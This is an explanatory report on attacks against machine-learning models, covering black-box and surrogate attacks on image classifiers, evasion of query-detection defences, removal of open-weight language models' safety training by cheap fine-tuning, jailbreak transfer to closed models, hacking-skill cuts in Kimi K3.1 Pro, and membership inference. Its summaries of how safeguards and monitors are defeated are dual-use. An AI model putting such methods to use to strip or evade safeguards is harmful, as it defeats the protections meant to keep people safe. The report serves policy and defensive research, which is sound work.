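*Square Attack* (2019), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, works without estimating a gradient. It adds faint vertical stripes to the picture, then shifts the colours of one randomly placed square at a time, keeping each change that moves the scores toward a wrong answer. Squares suit convolutional networks, which apply small grids of weights across the picture, because a uniform patch affects the result in the same way at many grid positions. Against one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels.

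If the service returns only labels, most small changes have no visible effect, but at the boundary between two labels they do. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, find a point on the boundary by repeated halving, make small random nudges from there, and record which side each one lands on. They estimate the direction of the gradient as

(1/B) × sum over b of φ(x + δu_b) × u_b

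where x is the boundary point, u_1 to u_B are the random directions, δ is a small step size, and φ is 1 if the nudged input gets a label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't.

The boundary of the four-parameter loan model passes through the point with income 0.5 and average debt and job tenure. Suppose an attacker who wants approval tries six small nudges from there, each changing two features by equal amounts:

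| Nudge (income, debt, years in job) | Decision | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Refused | (−1, −1, 0) |
| (1, −1, 0) | Approved | (1, −1, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1) | Approved | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, −1) | Approved | (1, 0, −1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | Refused | (0, −1, −1) |
| (0, 1, −1) | Refused | (0, −1, 1) |

The last column adds up to (2, −4, 0), which already points in roughly the same direction as the real weights, (2, −3, 1). The attack takes a step in the estimated direction, moves back toward the original input until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats.

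With 1,000 queries per image, this method found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images. The earlier attack by Brendel and colleagues needed 20,000 queries per image for the same result. Forcing one particular wrong label was harder. On CIFAR-10, the method needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to find changes as small as those from white-box attacks, and on ImageNet it couldn't match them within 25,000 queries.

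Newer attacks need fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, change every colour value by the same amount, so they only have to find which values to raise and which to lower. They choose a starting pattern from the mix of coarse shading and fine texture in the original image, which takes no queries, then improve it by reversing the direction of change in blocks of values. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, also search for a pattern of increases and decreases, but they aim for a particular wrong label and start from varied copies of a picture that already has that label.

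The table compares results for different targets. The result with scores comes from *Square Attack*, the results for a chosen label come from Yuan and colleagues, and the others come from Liu, Zhang and colleagues.

| Target | Attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ImageNet network | Scores | Any error | 73 on average | 100% |
| Undefended ImageNet network | Labels | Any error | 180 on average | 100% |
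| Four commercial image services | Labels | Any error | About 20 on average | 75% to 100% |
| Adversarially trained ImageNet network | Labels | Any error | Up to 1,000 | About 50% |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | Labels | Chosen label | Up to 5,000 | 81% |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Labels | Chosen label | Up to 5,000 | 6% |

The commercial services were from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. In 2019, Google allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, twenty queries take less than a second, so secrecy hardly slows an attacker down in such cases.

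However, these attackers had some advantages. On the undefended ImageNet network and the commercial services, they could change each colour value by 5% of its range, about three times the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Any wrong label also counted as a success. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this includes mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

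A chosen label is harder to reach because most directions never lead to it. Yuan and colleagues took directions from random ImageNet pictures of other classes and followed each as far as the colour range allowed. Only 0.5% of these directions produced the chosen label, compared with 10% of directions taken from pictures that already had that label.

### Attacking a surrogate

A query attack needs new queries for every image, whereas an attacker who trains a surrogate needs queries only for the training and can then attack any number of images offline.

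In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach for attackers who have neither the parameters nor a large data set. Their main target was a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They trained a surrogate in the usual rounds of labelling and retraining, starting with 150 images of digits. They made new images for each round by using the surrogate's gradient to shift the old ones in a direction where its answer was changing quickly. After six rounds, the surrogate classified 81% of test digits correctly.

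MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the images produced by applying the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples made with it. Attacks that used 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% of the time against one hosted by Google. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, and a neural-network surrogate with the same number of queries succeeded against it 87% of the time.

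The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, although people could still read the digits. In one test against a local model, raising the limit from 25% to 50% increased the success rate from 22% to 85%.

Attackers can also combine surrogates with queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a label-only attack that uses surrogates to improve its gradient estimates.

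### Why attacks transfer

Models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's. An attack can work even when the gradients match only loosely, because it gains from every feature it moves in the right direction and loses only from those it moves in the wrong one.

Suppose another lender's model has the weights 1.8 for income, −2.5 for debt and −0.2 for years in job. If each input can change by at most 1/6, the best attack on that model raises income and lowers debt and years in job. The same changes raise the original lender's score by (2 + 3 − 1) × 1/6 = 0.67. An attacker who knew the original weights could raise it by 1.

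Because an image has so many pixels, a surrogate can help an attacker even if its signs agree only weakly with the hidden model's. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 weights, knowing every sign raised the score by 3,072 steps, while guessing moved it by about 55. A surrogate with the right sign for only 60% of the weights still lets the attacker raise the score by about 614 steps. Real networks are not linear, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on image classifiers can succeed more than 70% of the time with the right signs for only the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's entries.

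Attacks also transfer between different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could stand in for every type of model studied except decision trees. Papernot and colleagues' basic neural-network surrogate agreed with a decision tree on 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other kinds of model. A tree's output jumps at its cut-offs, and a smooth surrogate may not reproduce those jumps well. But a small tree still has little protection if the service returns confidence values, because path finding can then copy it exactly.

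### Does it help to know that a model is defended?

A surrogate may be a poor guide if the target has a defence and the surrogate doesn't. Fenaux and colleagues studied this with nine transfer attacks and 181 models, 18 of which served as surrogates and the rest as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the attackers had to keep to the benchmark's usual limits. The attackers never queried the targets. Averaged over the nine attacks, Fenaux and colleagues found these error rates:

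| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, even if the defences differed. The robustness of a defended surrogate made little consistent difference. On ImageNet, though, two of the weakest attacks did slightly better against defended targets when the surrogate was undefended.

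Earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. The best of the nine attacks raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points.

An owner might therefore prefer not to reveal whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues tested this idea with game theory. The owner chooses a defended or an undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM, a many-step relative of the fast gradient sign method that is designed to transfer, the payoffs were:

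| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the owner does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker can predict that the owner will defend the model and so uses a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 29.47%. Announcing the defence doesn't change this rate, since the attacker would already have assumed the model was defended.

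ImageNet is different. If the attacker uses a defended surrogate, the owner is better off with an undefended model, at 34.84% instead of 36.41%. But if the owner always used an undefended model, the attacker would switch to an undefended surrogate and get 58.16%. The owner's best plan is to choose at random, using an undefended model with a probability q that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

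58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate. If the owner has to announce which model is in use, the defended one is the best choice. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and gets an error rate of 36.41%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Across the nine attacks and two data sets, disclosure hurt the owner in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. If the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt the owner by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Disclosure can never help the owner in this game, because announcing the model only removes the option of choosing one at random. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than the number of cases, and it is small. Using the most robust defended surrogate instead of the median one changed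 VNI-FGSM's result against defended CIFAR-10 models by 1.6 points, more than disclosure changed any result.

The ImageNet result also depends on how much the defences reduce accuracy. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM added 10.6 points to the error rate of undefended models and 8.1 points to that of defended ones. The undefended models still had a lower error rate under attack because their error rate was about four points lower to begin with. If defences did not reduce accuracy, the owner would have no reason to use an undefended model.

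An owner who chose at random could also publish the probability of 21.5% without losing anything, because the attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate. Only the outcome of the random choice has to stay secret, like a cryptographic key. Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security. But the owner in their game reveals only whether a defence exists, and the attacker never gets the model's parameters, so publishing them could harm the owner much more.

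### Comparing hidden and published models

White-box tests with the same limits give a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by not having the parameters. An attacker with the parameters can make typical undefended models misclassify every image. Without them, the best transfer attack in the study by Fenaux and colleagues reached an error rate of 98.4% on undefended CIFAR-10 models and 71.1% on undefended ImageNet models. Hiding an undefended model therefore gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, but it kept the answers right for more than a quarter of ImageNet images. An attacker who could also send queries would probably make the model misclassify many of those too.

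The best transfer attacks on defended models raised the average error rate by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on ImageNet. White-box attacks raise it by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet even for the most robust models in RobustBench, and by more for many other defended models. Athalye and colleagues measured a 53% error rate under white-box attack on an early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, while the best transfer attack on defended models produced an average error rate of 29.5%. These figures come from different sets of models, so they give only a rough estimate of how much protection secrecy gives.

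Papernot and colleagues compared attacks with the parameters to attacks through a surrogate model on a single target, a digit classifier with adversarial training. In one test, the fast gradient sign method fooled the classifier 29.6% of the time with the parameters and 10.3% of the time through a surrogate. But when they trained the classifier to resist smaller changes, an attack succeeded more often through a surrogate (38.5%) than with the parameters (10.1%).

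### Defences that only hide the gradient

An attacker with the parameters can also train a surrogate, so white-box access can't really be worse for the attacker than black-box access. If a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, the white-box attack was a poor choice for that model. Papernot and colleagues call the cause gradient masking, in which a defence removes the useful gradients but the adversarial examples still exist.

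Suppose the lender rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The score then changes only in sudden jumps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and can't be used to choose which features to change. But an applicant near the boundary can still get approved with a small change. The applicant can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives (2, −3, 1) as before, use it to choose the change, and then check the altered application against the real model.

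Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick in 2018. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden or useless gradients, and the researchers adapted their attack to each cause:

| Why the gradient was useless | How the attack adapted |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding had no usable gradient | Replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
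| The defence changed the input or network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh kept 55%, on handwritten digits. The other two defences did not hide their gradients, and both used forms of adversarial training.

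Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, as in the digit experiment. Others are that single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones, that random changes find errors which gradient attacks miss, and that larger changes don't increase the attacker's success. An attack that may change the image without limit should always succeed, so its failure is another sign. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the signs don't catch every case, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022).

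An owner who hides a model's gradient but still answers queries may gain very little protection, because query attacks don't need the gradient. On one digit classifier, projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%. The method in *Square Attack*, which used only the model's output scores, reduced it to 2.4%.

### Defences against repeated queries

A model's owner can also try to detect query attacks, because they send many similar inputs. Blacklight, one such defence, stores compact fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many of them match. In 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack, one designed to get around a particular defence. Their attack added random noise to each query so that the fingerprints would no longer match. Blacklight never detected this attack, but caught at least 95% of the runs of each earlier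 attack they compared with theirs.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that owners can deal with most query attacks by limiting the number of queries. That would help against attacks that need thousands of queries, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues fooled the undefended ImageNet network on 66% of images with at most 100 queries each. Papernot and colleagues add that attackers can spread their queries over several accounts. A limit is more useful if the model is already hard to fool. Against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Yuan and colleagues obtained the label they wanted for only 2% to 3% of images within 500 queries, and for 6% within 5,000.

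## What changes when the published model is a large language model?

An attack on a classifier works only if the owner's copy of the model makes the mistake. If the lender publishes its four-parameter loan model, anyone can download a copy and edit it. A refused applicant could set the weight on debt to 0 and get an approval from the edited copy, but this would not get them a loan, because the lender uses its own copy to decide.

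A large language model is different because it is useful to whoever runs it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from a modified copy on their own machine, even if the developer's copy would refuse. Unlike someone trying to fool an image classifier they can't inspect, they don't need an attack that also works on another system. Published weights therefore mainly add the ability to change the model.

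### Safeguards that don't survive a download

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and gains most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A developer that keeps the weights private can also filter requests and replies, watch for suspicious accounts, and fix newly discovered weaknesses.

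The filters and the monitoring are separate from the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave them out, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. The refusals are in the weights, but fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) can undo them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another team found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's safeguards.

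*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues to explain that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, so a little more training can bring them back. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions numerous open-weight models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

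A developer also can't take back released weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using and sharing it.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive retraining. It resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the simulated attacker alters the model's parameters or internal activity instead of its input.

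TAR, a prominent method from 2024, struggled to resist fine-tuning in tests by two other teams, according to O'Brien and colleagues, who also report that the treated models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Circuit breaking, also from 2024, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics and leave everything else unchanged. It held up fairly well against hostile prompts but quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapted such a model for a legitimate purpose could remove the safeguard by accident.

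O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments to the parameters) were enough to undo any of the existing methods, and that many failed after a few dozen.

Results from 2026 are not much better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat defenses against fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that "unlearning" methods, which try to delete particular knowledge from a trained model, tend to hide the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of these methods. Researchers are also working on safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but nobody has demonstrated one on a model as large as the leading ones.

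It is hard to say which defence is best, because each team has picked its own attacks and its own measure of success. To allow comparison, *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with built-in defences.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from learning dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

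The filter's first stage searched each pretraining document for words from a list and passed the roughly 92% that contained too few of those words to be suspicious. A small classifier then judged the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged.

To measure what the models knew, the team used a public test of related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

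The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good training material. The test and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

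Filtering does not help if the user supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them resist this too, but none of the defences worked when the attacker combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. *Open Technical Problems* notes that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and that nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

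The method also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. In other studies, models trained without toxic text sometimes became easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them is enough. A model doesn't need such knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

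Moonshot AI has tried something similar on a model about 400 times as large. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the company's earlier open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, it kept getting better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed both and kept the general programming material.

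It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores, which include one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
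| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that breaking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those. The biology test measured factual knowledge, which is easier to separate from everything else a model learns.

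The scores also measure the model as Moonshot released it, not how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' results offer limited reassurance here, because their models had never learned the subject, whereas K3.1 Pro is still good at it.

### Do attacks on open models work on closed ones?

Fine-tuning an open model doesn't change a closed one, but a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) developed on an open model might also work on a closed one. An attacker can use an open-weight model as a surrogate, compute gradients to find promising prompts, and then try them on a commercial service. This is more likely to fail than a similar attack on an image classifier with no other protection, because the service may have filters that the surrogate lacks. The company can also block a prompt after noticing it.

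Attackers can also work on the closed service directly. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, which works out to about 7% per attempt if the attempts are independent. Withholding a model's weights therefore still leaves a determined attacker with a fair chance of getting one forbidden answer. The figure does not measure how much open weights help, because it does not separate prompts developed on open models from others.

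Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed a closed model's safeguards that way. But the company still has the weights and can inspect the training examples, close the account or withdraw the altered model. *MAIAM* adds that removing safeguards costs far less when the weights are public.

### How much risk one more release adds

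The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the marginal risk of releasing an open model, which is the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is a better measure of what a release changes than the total harm the model could do, because people can already misuse closed models to some extent. It depends on how capable the open model is compared with existing alternatives and how much the safeguards on those alternatives restrict users.

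Open models are close behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a combined benchmark. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag at release hasn't shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

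The lag in a dangerous skill can be longer than the lag in general ability. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, put the best open model it had tested for hacking, GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind the closed leaders. The institute's earlier measurements had given 6 to 10 months. That same month it tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI. The results in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) include:

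| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

No one was defending the simulated network. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes the first row as a sign that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat, but the difference between what the public can do with open and closed models is smaller than the table suggests. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while paying customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Only three months later, K3.1 Pro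 solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own test.

Policy based on marginal risk can overlook risk that builds up over many releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out. If each new release adds 5% to the existing risk, no single release looks important, but twenty in a row would multiply the risk by about 2.7. The baseline also changes with each release. K3.1 Pro, at 81%, adds little for attackers who already have DeepSeek's model, at 85.7%, and DeepSeek's next model will look equally harmless compared with whatever is public by then.

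### Who favours release and who favours restraint

Moonshot's rule is to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argues that cyber abilities should spread gradually. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it also believes that open weights help more organisations check and secure their own software.

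Other supporters care more about who controls the technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Mozilla argues that none of these users could have rented what they needed. NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face also favour open weights, according to *MAIAM*, while Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most advanced models closed. Both positions are consistent with commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models.

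*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that open weights distribute power, avoid single points of failure and make safety research easier. The experiments on tampering are an example of such research, since outsiders could not have run them on a hosted model. But the document also warns that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. The Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, and in October 2026 China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

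American policy has so far leaned toward release. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a compromise between the two camps, in which developers keep releasing models but invest in safeguards that still work after others have modified them. It describes those safeguards as at an early stage.

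Much of the disagreement depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If they stop few attackers, an open model that is three months behind gives attackers little they didn't already have. If the safeguards stop most people and monitoring catches many of the rest, the same model gives many people an ability for the first time. The 50% success rate in ten attempts comes from skilled attackers, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. It also doesn't reflect the risk that a company will close an attacker's account after the third or fourth attempt, which doesn't exist with a downloaded model.

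The *Singapore Consensus* says that a worst-case assessment of an open model must consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. For K3.1 Pro, that would mean rerunning the hacking test on a copy retrained to pass it.

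## Do open parameters or explanations reveal private data?

Publishing a model can also expose private information about the people whose records trained it. An attacker might try to confirm that a particular borrower is in the lender's training set (membership inference) or to rebuild the records (reconstruction).

Most membership tests use the loss. For a borrower who repaid, this is −ln(p), where p is the model's predicted probability of repayment. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so a model tends to fit them better than other records. A low loss is only weak evidence of membership because some borrowers are easy to predict. Attackers therefore train reference models on similar data and check whether the lender's model fits the person's record better than reference models trained without it.

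Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, say that revealing membership is usually not a serious breach, and that researchers mostly use membership inference to measure how much a model leaks. But *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that an attacker can convert a sufficiently accurate membership test into a reconstruction attack, which is a worse breach, by running the test on a list of candidate records.

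The test has to be very accurate. Suppose each record has 15 yes-or-no answers, which allows 32,768 possible records, and the training set contains 100 of them. If the test wrongly accepts 1% of the records outside the set, the attacker ends up with about 327 false records and at most 100 real ones.

### Why an average can hide a leak

A test's true-positive rate is the share of training records it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records it flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

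Suppose a test identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and does no better than chance on all other records. Its AUC is 0.505, barely above chance, but if the training set contains a million people, the test exposes 10,000 of them. Another test could have an AUC of 0.6 without identifying anyone confidently. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 0.1% if there are enough test records. They add that unusual records tend to leak more than typical ones, so a small group can be at high risk even when the average risk is low.

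### The argument that outputs are enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that parameters don't improve the best possible membership test. They assumed that training on records z₁ to zₙ produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) × sum of ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

where ℓ is the loss on one record and T, the "temperature", sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, the total loss on the training records is all that makes one set of parameters more likely than another.

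To test whether z₁ was in the training set, the attacker asks how much more likely θ would be with that record than without it. If the other training records are fixed, their losses cancel, and the odds of membership change by a factor of

exp(−ℓ(θ, z₁)/T) ÷ average of exp(−ℓ(t, z₁)/T) over models t trained without z₁

If T is 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability that a model gave to what happened. Suppose a borrower repaid a loan. The lender's model gave repayment an 80% chance, while models trained without that borrower give it 40% on average. The odds that the borrower was in the training data double, so an attacker who started at 50% should now be 67% sure.

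The attacker can calculate the top of the fraction using only the loss on one record, which can be derived from the probability that a prediction service returns. The bottom comes from reference models. The full formula also averages over what the other training records might have been. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that white-box access adds nothing, but they compared it with access to a service that reveals the loss. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", publishing the parameters also gives the attacker the loss.

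### Which step the critics reject

Suri and colleagues reject the formula for how likely each set of parameters is because it suits a special training method that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of fairly large steps. The parameters that stochastic gradient descent reaches also depend on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

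The best test then has extra terms that measure how far the record would move the parameters and whether it would pull them in the same direction as the rest of the data. The attacker needs the parameters to compute either term. This proof has assumptions too, including that removing one record doesn't change the minimum loss or the curvature there. Suri and colleagues expect that to hold unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the people most at risk.

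They turned the formula into the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA), named after the matrix that describes the curvature. They compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack that uses reference models. The targets were small models trained on shopping records (Purchase-100), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits labeled odd or even (MNIST-Odd).

| Data | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IHA | True positives at 0.1% false positives, LiRA | True positives at 0.1% false positives, IHA |
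|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

On the shopping records, the AUC rose modestly, but the number of people the attack could identify with confidence rose almost eightfold. On the digits, the parameters didn't help the attack.

IHA requires the attacker to know every training record except the one in question. This is a large advantage over LiRA, and IHA performs much worse without it. To check whether this knowledge explained IHA's gain, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to two black-box attacks, on a smaller version of the shopping data. IHA had an AUC of 0.791, and the black-box attacks had 0.737 and 0.633. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 with less information, so the two black-box attacks probably did not use the extra information well.

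The experiments therefore support the claim that parameters contain extra information about membership, but they don't show that an outsider could use it. Suri and colleagues present IHA as a tool for auditors, who may already have the training data. IHA also requires a lot of computation, because the full curvature matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters.

### Newer attacks that need less knowledge

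Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, describe an attack better suited to someone who has downloaded a model. It relies on a theoretical result that training pushes the parameters of certain ReLU networks toward a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record. The attacker computes a gradient for every candidate record and finds the weights that reproduce the published parameters. Candidates with large weights were probably in the training set.

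In a linear model, the gradient for a borrower who repaid is the borrower's list of features. Suppose three such people have income, debt and job tenure of (1.5, −1, 1), (0.5, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Leaving aside the constant, the only combination of these lists that gives the lender's weights, (2, −3, 1), is the sum of the first two. The attacker concludes that the first two people were in the training set.

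The attack by Golbari and colleagues needs a pool of candidates that includes at least part of the training set. It can also miss training records far from the decision boundary, which should get weights near zero. But the attacker doesn't have to train reference models or know how the developer trained the target. Golbari and colleagues found that the best black-box attacks got much worse without such knowledge, and that their own attack then did better than those attacks and earlier white-box ones. They acknowledge that earlier white-box attacks lag behind the best black-box ones at low false-positive rates. Published parameters may therefore help most when the attacker knows little about the training.

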